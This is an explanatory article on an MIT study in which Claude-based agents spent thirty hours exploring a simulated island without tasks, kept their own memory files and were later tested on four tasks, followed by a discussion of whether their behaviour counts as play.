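# The MIT island study: how free exploration changed what AI agents could do later

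## What the study asked and what it found

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen artificial intelligence (AI) agents each spent thirty hours on a small simulated island with no task, goal, score or list of things to try. They climbed hills, stacked blocks, drew patterns on the ground, made up games, ran small tests of the island's physics and kept notes. Afterwards the researchers gave each agent four tasks on a fresh copy of the island, with an hour for each task. They gave the same four tasks to thirteen otherwise identical agents that had never been on the island.

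The agents with thirty hours of experience generally did better than the newcomers. One task was to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, the island's highest point, which agents cannot reach with a plain jump. The experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the newcomers 3.5. Experience also helped agents build many five-block towers and throw a block onto the Spire from the ground. The two groups did about equally well at the remaining task, building one tower as tall as possible.

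Both groups ran on the same AI model, which did not change during the thirty hours. Unlike the newcomers, the experienced agents had a folder of text files that they had written themselves.

Nathan Cloos, a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Antonio Norelli, a postdoctoral researcher there, are the first two of the paper's six authors. The others are Daniel Durbin, Jacob Andreas, Daniela Rus and Phillip Isola. They posted the paper on 5 October 2026 but were working on it by 5 June, when, according to the reference list, they consulted several web pages. A project page with the same title, *Is this Machine Playing?*, has replays that visitors can scrub through. It describes thirteen agents, one of which picked up a false belief about placing blocks and built far fewer towers as a result.

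All thirteen agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer the company's strongest model. Claude Opus 4.8 came after it, followed by Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which set new records in software engineering and office work, as the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reported.

### Models, agents and memory

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it plausibly, a small piece at a time. The continuation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. Developers normally don't change the weights after training, so the model retains nothing from a conversation unless other software stores it.

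A language model on its own only writes text. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act repeatedly, observe the results and keep files. The software sends the model a description of the situation, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Programmers use agents every day as coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. When someone asks for a change to a program, the assistant reads the files, edits them, runs the program, reads any error messages and tries again.

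Cloos and colleagues had an unmodified Claude Code act on a simulated island instead of working on a software project. It moved a body there by sending short commands over a network connection, much as it might query a website. They named the resulting agent Eko.

The text a language model can take in at one time, called its context, has a maximum size. An agent fills it quickly because every command and every result goes in. Coding assistants handle this by summarising the conversation when it grows too long and continuing from the summary. This was not enough on the island, where the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. So the team split the thirty hours into one-hour sessions. At the end of each session, it wiped the conversation and returned the island to its starting state, and the agent kept only its files.

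An agent in its twentieth hour knew only what it had written down about the previous nineteen. Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, describes thirty "uninterrupted" hours, which wrongly suggests one long stretch of accumulating memory.

The resets make the comparison between the two groups easier to interpret. An agent like Eko could in principle keep experience in its weights, its context or its files. The weights never changed, and the context was lost at the end of each hour, so anything the experienced agents had learned had to be in their files. The newcomers began with versions of those files that contained only instructions for filling them in.

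### Learning without demonstrations or rewards

Engineers usually teach a machine a skill in one of two ways. In supervised learning, they give it demonstrations, meaning examples of the skill done well, and adjust its weights until its output resembles the examples. Bowen Baker and colleagues used roughly this method in 2022 to train a program to play the video game Minecraft from online videos of people playing it. In reinforcement learning, engineers let the machine try things and score each attempt with a number called the reward. Training then makes the high-scoring actions more likely. David Silver and colleagues used this method for a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a reward based on the result of each game (2018).

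To train an agent with demonstrations or rewards, a person has to know beforehand what good performance looks like, because they must supply the demonstrations or write the rule that scores behaviour. This is easier in chess, where the rules define who wins, than in an unfamiliar place, where nobody yet knows which skills will matter. Norelli told *MIT Technology Review* that the field lacked a machine able to learn "without an external intelligent entity providing demonstration or rewards", according to the press summary *Media Monitor* (2026).

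Young children learn a lot this way. The psychologists Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz, whose work Cloos and colleagues cite, found in 2007 that preschoolers, without needing rewards from adults, explored more in their play when the evidence in front of them had more than one possible explanation.

AI researchers have tried to give machines something similar since at least 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for "curious control systems". In methods like this, a program predicts what will happen next and earns a reward where its predictions are poor or improving, so it explores the parts of its world it cannot yet predict. Later researchers built agents that set their own goals and practised reaching them, and programs that kept producing new problems for an agent to solve.

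Cloos and colleagues argue that an engineer still decides what counts as progress in these methods, though they do not dispute that the methods produce varied behaviour. The engineer chooses to measure surprise, novelty or improvement, and training then usually changes the agent to increase it. The island had no such measure. Cloos told Wright that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, to see what autonomous agents do when nobody tells them what to do.

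The experiment could do without a reward because Opus 4.7 had already learned a great deal, including what a tower is, how basketball works and how to run a controlled comparison. It had learned this from text that people wrote and from training at Anthropic. "No demonstrations or rewards" therefore describes only the thirty hours, not the model's earlier training. According to *Media Monitor*, Isola told *MIT Technology Review* that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play"; it had learned from human culture, and engineers had trained it, before it reached the island.

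The island did not exist when Anthropic trained the model, so the training data could not have included it. The agents received a list of available actions, such as jumping, placing and throwing, but not the world's code or a description of its quirks. The designers deliberately hid at least one thing. Throwing the island's one large rock hard enough creates new blocks where it hits, and an agent that never discovers this has only the original twelve blocks to build with. General knowledge of physics does not reveal this, so an agent can learn it only by throwing the rock or by reading a note from an earlier session in which it did.

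The study asks what an already capable agent, rather than one learning from nothing, does in an unfamiliar world when nobody has said which activities are worth pursuing, and whether it is better at anything afterwards.

### Three separate claims

The answer in the paper consists of three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The agents generated their own activities rather than waiting or pursuing a single objective for thirty hours. One agent drew a figure on the ground in each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, checking a list of its earlier figures to choose a shape it hadn't drawn. Another began with a simple game of throwing and catching and developed it into juggling over many sessions. All thirteen agents started from identical conditions, but their histories diverged widely.

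It is hard to tell how far these activities were the agents' own. The team assigned no task, but it did supply a persona, a short text describing Eko as curious and easily bored, and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted. A reader could reasonably suspect that the model was acting out a character. Because of this possibility, the researchers also ran agents with changed instructions and others on different models.

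The researchers also claim that the activities resemble play, an idea reflected in the paper's title. They took four features of play from the literature on humans and animals: players invent rules and challenges, return to an activity in varied forms, treat objects as things they are not, and pursue goals for their own sake. The team then looked for those features in the recordings and transcripts. The claim is about outward behaviour, and the researchers say they have not identified the mechanisms inside the model that produce it.

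The team used criteria for animal play from Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee, who agrees that the work meets some of them. Other researchers wanted more evidence of cognition and motivation before calling the behaviour play, *Media Monitor* reports. Some of that disagreement is about what "play" should mean, which more time on the island would not resolve.

For anyone who wants to build useful agents, the most important claim is that the thirty hours gave the agents knowledge they could use later. It is also the easiest claim to test, because the four later tasks have scores. As a more direct check, the researchers took an experienced agent, erased every mention of one technique from its files, and ran it again to see whether it had lost the matching skill. In the cases they chose, performance changed on the tasks where that technique mattered. An agent that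 had written down a mistake kept acting on it, so the files could also do harm.

Notes from thirty hours of unassigned activity roughly tripled the number of objects on the Spire, whether or not a machine can be said to play. The scores don't establish that playfulness helped, because they compare thirty hours on the island with no time there. Agents told to practise stacking and throwing for thirty hours might have done as well or better, since the later tasks consisted of stacking and throwing. The case for free exploration is stronger when nobody knows the later tasks in advance. The study tested a mild version of that situation, because the agents didn't know what the tasks would be but did them on the same island, with the same blocks and the same rock.

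## How the agent and the island work

Cloos and colleagues built Eko from Claude Code, a coding assistant, keeping its usual tools and settings. They added a control program that starts and restarts the assistant, a connection to a body on the island, and a folder of files that survives each restart. All thirteen agents used version 2.1.116 of Claude Code.

### One session, from "Begin" to the reset

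The control program opens each session with a one-word message, "Begin". By then the agent already has several pages of text: Claude Code's standard instructions, followed by about a page of instructions that the researchers wrote, the persona file, the whole semantic memory file, and a list of one-line summaries from the episodic memory file.

The researchers' page first introduces the agent as Eko, "a being living in your world." The rest of the page explains where the folder is, how to reach the island, and what each memory file is for, and warns that nothing outside the folder will last. It doesn't mention any activity on the island.

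An agent in its tenth session therefore starts with all its general knowledge in view, but only a sentence about each past event. If it needs the details of an event, it has to open the log.

The agent has to request the manual for its body from the island's server, since the starting text doesn't include it. The manual is a file called API.md that lists the commands and how to send them. The agent then asks for an observation, a text description of everything on the island, and sends its first command. The server responds to every command with a new observation, which includes a line giving the result of the agent's last action.

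The record of one newcomer, whose task was to build five-block towers, shows how this works. The agent read off its own position and those of the twelve blocks, then tried to pick one up. It got an out-of-range error, so it walked closer and tried again, and it worked. It couldn't put the block down at first because it had chosen the spot where it was standing. It chose another spot, walked around a low platform that was in the way, and managed to put the block down once it also specified an angle. Before going on to the second block, it wrote down what it had learned.

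The island doesn't pause while the model writes its next message. A block in the air keeps falling, and the body keeps walking towards the last target the agent gave it. Results can also arrive late. The same newcomer spent some time working around an "occupied" error before realising it came from an earlier command.

Developers train coding assistants to finish a job and then hand the conversation back to the user. Eko often does this, although it has no user. Each time, the control program sends the same reply: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers told Eko about these automatic replies in advance and advised it not to get stuck responding to them.

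Five minutes before the hour is up, the control program sends the agent a warning of the reset and a request to update its memory files. This is a final reminder, since the researchers also instructed the agent to revise its notes from time to time during the session. The program then resets the conversation and the island, but not the folder, and sends "Begin" again.

The resets are meant to prevent idling, in which the agent answers each request to continue with almost nothing and sends no command to the island. Idling can go on for a long time, probably because a language model continues the text it has, and a long run of empty answers makes another one likely. Starting a new conversation removes those answers from the text the model continues.

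Cloos and colleagues write that resetting helped, but they give no figures for activity before and after. Some idle spells remained. In its seventeenth hour, agent 9 built a spiral galaxy out of blocks and wrote that it was resting on the edge. When it was then asked several times to continue, it replied each time with a single full stop. The team expects measures like resetting to become unnecessary as agents get better at working for long stretches.

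The thirty one-hour sessions are measured in real time, so they include the time when the body stands still, such as while the model generates text, while the agent edits its notes and during a few short outages of the model provider's service. In the later tests, the control program sent the goal in place of "Begin".

### The two memory files

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished between episodic memory, which holds events a person has lived through, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge. Cloos and colleagues gave Eko a file for each kind and wrote instructions for both.

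The episodic memory file is a log. Each entry has a time, a short one-sentence summary in the past tense, and a paragraph with somewhat more detail. The agent writes an entry after something has happened, never as a plan. It is supposed to leave out coordinates and step-by-step movements, as well as anything it learned, which goes in the other file.

Agents may add entries to the end of the log but may not rewrite or delete old ones, so an agent that finds a mistake has to correct it in a new entry. Agent 10 did this in its twenty-second hour. It had logged ten successful rounds of juggling two blocks, then worked out from the timing that in most of them it had grabbed each block again almost as soon as it let go. It added an entry withdrawing the claim. In the semantic memory file, where rewriting is allowed, it replaced the faulty recipe with a corrected one.

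The semantic memory file is closer to a handbook. It begins with a page of instructions on how to keep it, and everything below them is the agent's own. The researchers asked for one section per topic, such as an object, a place or an action, written for a reader who arrives with no memory of the session. They suggested four tags for the entries:

- *verified*, for something the agent has tested and can trust;
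- *fact*, for a stable truth about the island, with the reason if it isn't obvious;
- *mistake*, for a pitfall, with its cause and a rule for avoiding it;
- *hypothesis*, for something untested, with a note on how strong the evidence is and what would confirm or refute it.

Agent 9's file has an entry, tagged *verified*, that walking into a block doesn't push it. The entry includes the test, in which the agent placed a block on open ground, walked into it, and measured a shift of only about two centimetres. The file also has a prediction, marked as untested, of how high a throw from the top of the Spire would go.

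These tags are only as reliable as the agent's judgement. No person or other program checks whether a test was sound before the agent marks a claim *verified*, and the agent reads that label with the claim in the next session. The instructions require the agent to rewrite a belief as soon as it turns out to be wrong, but the agent has to notice the error first.

Another rule makes old errors harder to spot. The researchers wanted the handbook to describe what is true now, so they barred dates and session numbers from it and kept the history of each belief in the log. As a result, a claim the agent tested once in its second hour looks the same twenty sessions later as one it has confirmed many times.

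The instructions also encourage agents to tidy the files, including by merging sections that cover the same topic, but the agents mostly added text and rarely deleted anything. Both files grew at a roughly steady rate over the thirty hours, faster for some agents than for others. As the files grew, so did the text at the start of each session.

### The persona file

SOUL.md is a short text that the agent receives at the start of every session with an instruction not to change it. Cloos and colleagues took its format and style from OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant once called Clawdbot.

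The agent's description opens with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot but is "becoming someone". According to the next part, the agent is curious, gets bored easily, and loves exploring and learning new things. It hates acting blindly, so it always wants to look at its surroundings to know what is happening. It has strong opinions and should commit to them. It can joke if the jokes come naturally, and it can swear "when it lands". According to the last part, the agent wakes up fresh each session and persists through its files.

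When the newcomer in the tower test found a way to get more blocks, it wrote "Holy shit", a phrase that SOUL.md offers as an example. The file doesn't mention towers, games, sports or experiments.

### Programs the agents write for themselves

Eko can do anything in its folder that a coding assistant can do in a software project, including writing programs. The agents wrote many programs, mostly in Python, and kept them from one session to the next.

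Programs are useful partly because they can time commands precisely. Agent 9 found that the last hop up to the Peak, the island's second-highest point, only works if the move command follows the jump command by about 0.12 seconds. A model that has to write out each command cannot reliably hit that interval, but a program can send the first command, wait 0.12 seconds and send the second.

Programs also mean that the model doesn't have to supervise long, repetitive jobs. In its nineteenth hour, agent 12 wrote a program that arranges the twelve blocks into a Christmas tree on the ground. It lists twelve block positions, starting at the foot of the trunk. For each position, it also lists a place for the body to stand and a waypoint, chosen so that the body doesn't walk into blocks already on the ground.

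The program first checks which positions have a block and skips them. For each remaining position, it walks the body to the supply of loose blocks, picks up the nearest one, waits 1.5 seconds for the result, and tries again from closer if the pickup failed. Then it walks the body through the waypoint to its standing place and puts the block down. If that fails, it drops the block at a designated spot and goes on to the next position. Once agent 12 had written the program, it could send dozens of commands without the model composing any of them.

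Other programs make up for missing commands. Eko has no command for turning on the spot, so agent 9 wrote a program that starts the body walking in a new direction and stops it when it faces the right way. The agent measured that a half turn moves the body about five metres, and it warned in its notes against using the program on small platforms. Agent 9 also had programs for listing nearby objects, building a sundial, and setting up ten blocks as bowling pins. In its notes, it called the sundial program flaky because each block the program set down became an obstacle on the way to the next one.

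### What is on the island

Cloos and colleagues give the island's size as 110 metres on their project page. Water surrounds the island, which has eleven flat-topped platforms. The lowest are two metres high, the Peak is eleven metres high, and the Spire, a column four metres square, is twenty metres high.

The objects an agent can carry are twelve cubes, one large rock and one ring. The cubes are 75 centimetres on each side and lie in a cluster about fifteen metres from the agent's starting point at the centre. The rock sits on a low platform called SmallPlateau. The ring lies on the ground in the south-east. Any object that falls in the water is gone until the next reset. If the agent falls in, it reappears at its starting point, and some agents used this as a quick way back there.

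Eko's body is a lobster that walks on two legs, which Wright thinks is probably a reference to Clawdbot. Only human viewers see it, because the agents receive no images and the observations give the body's position and the direction it faces, but not its appearance.

An observation is a structured list that gives each object's name, position, size, angle, colour and shape. SmallPlateau, for example, has its centre at (−30, 1, 28) and measures 10 by 2 by 8 metres. The middle coordinate is height. Since the centre is one metre up and the platform is two metres thick, its top is two metres above the ground. An agent has to work out from numbers like these whether it can step onto an object, whether one block will rest on another, and what is in its path.

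The list covers the whole island, so an agent knows from the first minute where everything is. Exploring mostly means finding out what actions do, such as how high the body can jump, whether it can stand on the rock, and where a thrown block lands. The names give some help. "Spire", "Summit" and "SteppingStone" come from the island's own data, and a model that has learned from human writing can easily take them as suggestions to climb.

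### Six commands

An agent controls its body with six commands. The limits in the table come from Cloos and colleagues, except for the behaviour of MoveTo and the height of a jump, which agent 9 worked out for itself.

| Command | What the body does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| MoveTo | Walks towards a position | Goes in a straight line and stops at the first obstacle |
| Jump | Jumps upwards | About 6.7 metres |
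| Stop | Stops moving | None |
| Pickup | Takes hold of a cube, the rock or the ring | Within 6 metres, one object at a time |
| Place | Puts the held object at a chosen position and angle | Within 7 metres, in a free space |
| Throw | Releases the held object in a chosen direction | Speed from 0 to 10 metres per second |

The simple commands have complications that aren't explained in the manual. To get onto a platform, an agent has to jump and then send MoveTo while its body is still in the air. A thrown object gets an extra upward push, plus a share of the body's speed at that moment.

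The place action has the strictest requirements. In the tower test, the newcomer could not place a 75-centimetre cube with its centre at a height of 0.375 metres, which is where the centre lies when the cube rests on the ground. Asking for a height of one metre worked, and the block dropped the rest of the way. Presumably the simulation treats a block that just touches the ground as overlapping it. The agent sees only an error message that the space is occupied, so it could easily conclude that placing doesn't work.

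### How throwing the rock makes new blocks

Most of the island follows ordinary mechanics, in which objects fall, collide and come to rest. The designers added one rule: when the rock hits something with enough speed and energy, up to eight new cubes appear at the point of impact.

The rock stays whole, although the study's name for this technique is rock-shattering and Wright describes agents smashing the rock into smaller ones. An agent can therefore throw it repeatedly, and agent 9 concluded that its supply of blocks was unlimited. The new cubes appear in the observations as ImpactBlock, and agents can carry and stack them like the original twelve.

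The number of cubes varies from throw to throw. When the newcomer in the tower test tried the technique, its first three throws produced one, two and three cubes. It ended up with 22 loose blocks, though some came from one of its own towers, which the impacts had knocked over.

The extra blocks disappear at the hourly reset, so an agent has to make them again to have more than twelve in its next session.

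### The engine underneath

The island runs on Clawblox, an open-source simulation engine that Cloos and colleagues built. A physics library called Rapier calculates how solid objects move and collide. A separate script defines the world, including its platforms and objects, the six commands and the rule about the rock. The script is written in Luau, a programming language from the games company Roblox. Researchers can build a different world by writing a new script, without changing the engine.

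Clawblox is a game engine that accepts commands and returns observations over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, whereas ordinary game engines are designed for a player with a screen and a controller. Any coding assistant that can send a web request from a terminal can therefore control a body in it. The engine can run without drawing graphics, which makes it practical to keep many agents going for days. It can also put several agents in one world and let them chat, or include pictures in the observations, but the island study used neither option. The manual still described the chat function, and several agents used it to announce their achievements, although no one else was on the island to read them.

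The engine also keeps a complete recording. It saves the full state of the world every sixty simulation steps and only the changes in between. To show a moment, it loads the last full state saved before it and applies the changes up to that point. The researchers can compare the result with the agent's transcript. If an agent writes that it has reached the top of the Spire, they can check where its body was at the time.

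The agents run in a sealed-off environment whose only network connection is to the island.

### Climbing the Spire with a rock and two blocks

Agent 9's route up the Spire combines most of these pieces. The nearest platform, called Summit, is ten metres high, and a jump from there ends well short of twenty metres, so the body needs something higher to stand on.

The agent's semantic memory file describes the route in ten numbered steps, with coordinates. First the agent fetches the rock from SmallPlateau, about sixty metres north of the Spire. It carries the rock up a chain of platforms, from SteppingStone to TallMesa to TowerBase to Summit. It needs the chain because TowerBase is seven metres high, slightly more than the body can jump from the ground. On Summit the agent places the rock next to the Spire's eastern side. Then it jumps off the southern edge, which doesn't harm the body, and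 walks to the blocks. It takes one, climbs the same chain and places the block on the rock. Then it repeats the trip for a second block.

The file also has the measurements that explain why two blocks are necessary. Summit is at ten metres, and a jump from it takes the body's feet to 16.67 metres, so a jump adds 6.67 metres to the height of whatever the agent is standing on. The rock is 2.1 metres high, so on Summit its top is at 12.1 metres. Each block adds 0.75 metres.

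| Standing on | Height of the surface (m) | Highest point of the feet (m) | Compared with the Spire's top at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 10.00 | 16.67 | 3.33 short |
| The rock | 12.10 | 18.77 | 1.23 short |
| The rock and one block | 12.85 | 19.52 | 0.48 short |
| The rock and two blocks | 13.60 | 20.27 | 0.27 above |

Agent 9 recorded the jump heights in the first and third rows. The other two are the height of the surface plus 6.67 metres. With one block the body falls 0.48 metres short, and a second block raises it by 0.75 metres, leaving 0.27 metres to spare. As a rough check on the first row, Agent 1's jump fell 3.3 metres short on its earliest attempt at the Spire, before it had found anything useful to stand on.

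Agent 9 climbed the Spire before it had worked all this out. In its second hour it read its own note that the rock could not be placed, tried again with a higher target position, and succeeded. It put the rock on Summit, climbed on, jumped and fell short. It then threw a block on top of the rock, added another, climbed the stack and reached the top. In the replay caption on their project page, Cloos and colleagues mention only one cube on the rock, but by the agent's own measurements one would not have been enough.

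In the last steps of the written route, the agent leaves a block on the Spire as a crown. It carries a third block up to Summit, jumps onto the stack, and then jumps to the Spire, still holding the block. The Spire's top is so small that the agent's body gets in the way of any placement near the middle. Agent 9 solved this by standing towards the south-east corner and placing the block towards the north-west.

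Every reset removes the stack, so an agent that wants to climb the Spire in a new session has to carry everything up again. Three other agents got up with a plain column of blocks. By agent 9's figures, such a column on Summit would have to be five blocks high, so an agent that carries each block up would need five trips, compared with three when it uses the rock.

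## What the agents did in thirty hours, and whether it was play

Cloos and colleagues first watched replays, noted the activities that kept coming up, and turned them into a fixed list, which researchers on animal behaviour call an ethogram. They then had Claude Opus 4.7, the language model that also ran the agents, apply the list to all 390 hours of recordings.

### How a model labelled the recordings

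Besides the recordings of the island, the researchers had each agent's memory files and session transcripts. A transcript contains the model's reasoning and messages, its commands and their results, and its edits to files.

The model judge used the transcripts to divide every session into stretches of at least five minutes, with no gaps, and gave each stretch one label. Twenty-five labels describe activities, in five groups: building, ground patterns, sports, climbing and experiments. Three more mark time the agent spent only on its files, time it spent resting, and outages of the model provider's service. The researchers told the judge to label what an agent was doing, whatever its larger aim.

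In a separate step, the judge checked each agent's final memory files for twenty activities and techniques. The resulting table lists what each agent recorded doing, but not when.

Both methods miss some of what the agents did. In its fourth hour, agent 1 threw a block straight up, and the block landed and stayed on its head. The agent treated it as a hat, wrote programs for walking around with it, and timed how long it balanced. If something like this lasts four minutes, the judge has to count it as part of whatever the agent did before or after. The fixed list also hides variety, because two monuments that look nothing alike can both count as "structure".

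The table has a different weakness, since it depends on what agents chose to write down and whether it was true. The researchers could check some entries against the recordings. Eight agents wrote that they had climbed the Spire, and the recordings show all eight on top of it.

### What the thirteen agents did

Those eight climbed the Spire at very different times, agent 9 in its second hour and agent 11 in its thirtieth. Agent 11 had been throwing things at the Spire for much of its run, but it didn't set itself the goal of standing on top until its last session. It planned to build a monument on the neighbouring platform and use it as a step. Once it had the rock up there, it abandoned the monument and used the rock instead.

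Four agents each built a tower of ten or more blocks in a single column. Agent 6 finished its first in hour 2, agent 3 in hour 9 and agent 2 in hour 15. Twelve of the thirteen agents recorded the combination of jumping and moving that gets the body onto a platform. Agent 12 was the exception and never stood on one.

Several agents turned the ring into a hoop or a target, and some set up blocks as bowling pins. They also ran experiments, which the researchers define as stating a hypothesis, testing it systematically and recording a discovery. Some decorated the island. In its ninth hour, agent 8 put blocks on one platform after another until every movable object on the island was part of a structure.

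Some agents, including 11 and 12, also spent time doing nothing. The judge was to label a stretch as resting if the agent had deliberately decided to rest, and the transcripts often describe these pauses as deliberate. This is a generous reading, because a resting agent behaves just like an idling one, and often the only difference is a sentence about resting that the agent wrote beforehand.

The pauses did not always last until the reset. In its twenty-eighth hour, agent 11 finished a monument and then sent hundreds of nearly empty replies. It then returned to a question its notes listed as settled, whether the rock could go on top of a platform called TowerBase, and set off to try again.

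### Agents 9 and 12

Agent 9 tried to climb the Spire in its first hour, kept getting stuck against the walls of other platforms, and gave up. Instead, it laid eight blocks in a circle around its starting point and at one stage shut itself inside. After it reached the top of the Spire in the second hour, it went back down for the ring of blocks and carried that up.

In the fourth hour, the agent spelled EKO on the ground in 31 blocks, using a grid three blocks wide and five high for each letter. The twelve original blocks were not enough, so it made nineteen more by throwing the rock. It had to walk around the half-finished letters as it worked. It later called the result "a monument to who I am", according to Cloos and colleagues' project page.

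In the tenth hour, agent 9 decided to play basketball. It laid the ring on a platform as a hoop, chose a place on the ground to shoot from, and got two blocks through. A longer shot fell well short. It then climbed the platform to try a dunk, but the block came to rest on another block instead of dropping through. The agent gave up basketball and tried to build the tallest tower it could inside the ring. An hour later it was bowling with the rock, and its first roll scattered seven of ten pins.

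From the fifteenth hour on, the agent mostly laid patterns on the ground, a different one each hour, and often looked for a kind it hadn't made yet. It built a five-pointed star, then a figure with three arms, one with six points, and one with eight sides. Later it made constellations and a solar system with eight planets. To add a ninth planet after running out of blocks, it took apart its sun, which was made of the rock and the ring. It threw the rock to produce more blocks, put one down as Pluto, and rebuilt the sun in the same place.

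Agent 12 also set out for the Spire in its first hour, planning to leave the ring on top as a flag. At the first wall, it jumped and measured a rise of two centimetres. It wrongly concluded in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing. It threw the ring onto a lower platform instead, called that a monument, and threw blocks up beside it. In the third hour, it landed a block on the Peak from the ground. It then walked across the island to the foot of the Spire and wrote a message about how far short its throws fell.

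Every hour from hour 2 to hour 30, agent 12 arranged the same twelve blocks and the ring into a figure on the ground. The figures included a compass, a clock, a heart, an anchor, a butterfly and an hourglass.

The project page describes one agent, presumably agent 12, as having developed "a sophisticated taste" for drawing on the ground. Taste is one explanation, but agent 12 also had fewer options than the others because it believed it could not climb. Its habit of checking a list of past figures and adding a new one could also have kept the series going. A lack of alternatives is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because agent 9 could climb anything on the island and still spent much of the second half of its run on ground patterns. Every reset also put twelve identical blocks back in a heap near the starting point, and arranging them differently is an obvious thing to do.

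### Four signatures of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four features of play, which they call signatures: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals held lightly. Besides Burghardt's work on animals, they draw on Johan Huizinga's *Homo Ludens* (1938), Roger Caillois's *Man, Play and Games* (1961) and Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which are mainly about people.

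Suits defines playing a game as voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles. In its twenty-ninth hour, agent 1 placed eight blocks around a monument and visited each in turn. It then jumped from one block to the next, found that this worked, and announced that it would try to go all the way around without touching the ground. The ground was flat, so it could easily have walked. It completed the circuit in eight hops.

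Agent 11's building is a good example of repetition with variation. It threw the rock onto a platform, laid the ring on the rock, and dropped a block through the hole in the ring. It called this a Trinity. Each reset destroyed the structure, and over fifteen hours the agent built ten of them in different places, including one at ground level and another where a badly aimed throw had left the rock. It usually finished by climbing onto the top block, jumping, and writing down the height, a measurement it called ceremonial in its notes.

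In one case of make-believe, agent 10 arranged twelve blocks in a circle as a clock face. When the actual time reached 16:00, it walked to the four o'clock position and stood there as the hour hand.

Cloos and colleagues describe the last signature, which is harder to pin down, as having goals but pursuing them for their own sake. In one of their examples, agent 1 noticed in hour 22 that 25 blocks left over from rock throws lay scattered across the plain. It named them a stone forest and walked through it before the reset, writing "I want to feel it now", although the walk produced nothing it could use.

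When the researchers searched for this signature, however, they looked for an agent changing, dropping or reinterpreting a goal it had set itself, which is slightly different. In its last hour, agent 9 set out to build a "World Tree" with blocks for a trunk, the ring for a canopy and four roots. The trunk collapsed when the ring went on. Instead of rebuilding it, the agent kept the roots, decided that the fallen blocks were petals, and finished the figure as a "Halo Compass".

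The agent treated its goal flexibly, but that doesn't show it was building for the sake of building. People also change their plans at work when something goes wrong, and many chess players pursue a goal for its own sake without ever changing it.

### What the 495 episodes count

To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers gave a model judge the transcripts and episodic memory of one agent at a time. They asked it to act as an ethologist, a scientist who studies animal behaviour, and to list every episode with at least one of the four signatures. It found 495 episodes in the thirteen runs, or about 38 per agent.

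The judge's instructions included some safeguards against overcounting play. Speech alone didn't count, so an agent couldn't qualify just by announcing a game. The judge had to support each episode with exact excerpts and evidence of physical action from the transcript. It was also told twice that finding no episodes was acceptable, but it was asked for an exhaustive report, which could encourage it to find more.

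The total depends heavily on how the judge grouped events. It listed agent 11's Trinities as one episode, and agent 1's throwing, catching and juggling between hours 6 and 30 as another. Agent 10 therefore didn't necessarily play nearly twice as much as agent 1, even though the list has 50 episodes for agent 10 and 27 for agent 1.

The criteria for inclusion were also broad. The judge could count any new goal an agent set itself under "self-made rules", and since nobody had given the agents a goal, almost any new project qualified. Abandoning a goal counted too. In its twenty-fourth hour, agent 11 finished a monument and planned to climb it. It jumped once, fell short, and decided that the monument was enough. The judge listed this as a separate episode.

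For a separate comparison between models, the researchers wrote stricter instructions and used Claude Opus 5 to score episodes from 0 to 100 on each signature. In one example given to Opus, simply moving a ball towards a target scores 0 for self-made rules, while requiring the ball to bounce exactly three times before every attempt scores 50. By that standard, setting a new goal doesn't count as making a rule, so the 495 episodes are better evidence that the agents kept finding things to do than that each of those things was play.

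Cloos and colleagues don't name the model that compiled the list of 495, but both judges they name are Claude models. A Claude judge may describe events much as a Claude agent does, and so accept too readily that a pause was a rest or that a heap of blocks was a memorial. The researchers report no comparison with human observers. They also don't report running the judge on agents working on assigned tasks, which would show how many "play" episodes it finds in ordinary work.

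The agents make this problem worse by constantly describing what they do in human terms. Wright recounts how agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a block in the water. The agent then set out four blocks in a diamond, walked to each point in turn, and stood in the middle for the rest of the session. Wright writes that it behaved "as if it had lost some beloved comrades", and quotes the researchers' report as calling the walk "a small rite". That phrase most likely comes from the list of episodes, whose titles and summaries were written by the model that acted as judge. Both phrases are interpretations of what the agent physically did.

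The agents' words are also useful evidence of what they were trying to do, which someone who studies octopuses has to guess. Before agent 1 set off, it stated its rule about not touching the ground, so the researchers can check from the recording whether it kept to the rule.

In its second hour, agent 2 placed six blocks in a hexagon, each turned to match its position in the ring, and found that it had shut itself in. It picked up one of the blocks to get out, then carried it back and closed the gap, which trapped it again. It repeated this until it found a way to get out and leave the hexagon intact. Its movements alone, without anything it said, show that it was keeping to a requirement nobody had imposed.

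Make-believe is the signature of play that depends most on what the agents wrote. Without agent 10's messages about the clock, the only event at 16:00 would be an agent walking to a spot near a block and stopping.

### Burghardt's five criteria

Burghardt set out his criteria for play in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005). People more readily say an animal is playing when it resembles them, and as Pellis and Pellis explain in *Play Behavior*, he wanted a definition that relied less on such impressions. He was interested in animals that few people thought capable of play, such as Pigface, a softshell turtle he had seen batting a basketball around at the National Zoo in Washington.

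A definition of this kind suits Eko well, because Eko writes fluent, enthusiastic English, which invites people to see themselves in it.

Held and Špinka (2011) summarise the five criteria, which appear below beside the signatures that come closest to them.

| Burghardt's criterion | Closest signature in the island study |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is not fully functional: parts of it don't help the animal survive at the time | Self-made rules, in part |
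| It is rewarding in itself | Goals held lightly, in part |
| It differs in form or timing from the serious version | None |
| The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form | Repetition with variation |
| It begins when the animal is relaxed and faces no immediate threat | None |

According to *Defining and Recognizing Play*, a behaviour must meet each of the five criteria in at least one respect, so strong evidence for two or three is not enough.

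The fourth criterion is the clearest match. Agent 11's Trinities and agent 12's figures came back many times and were rarely the same twice.

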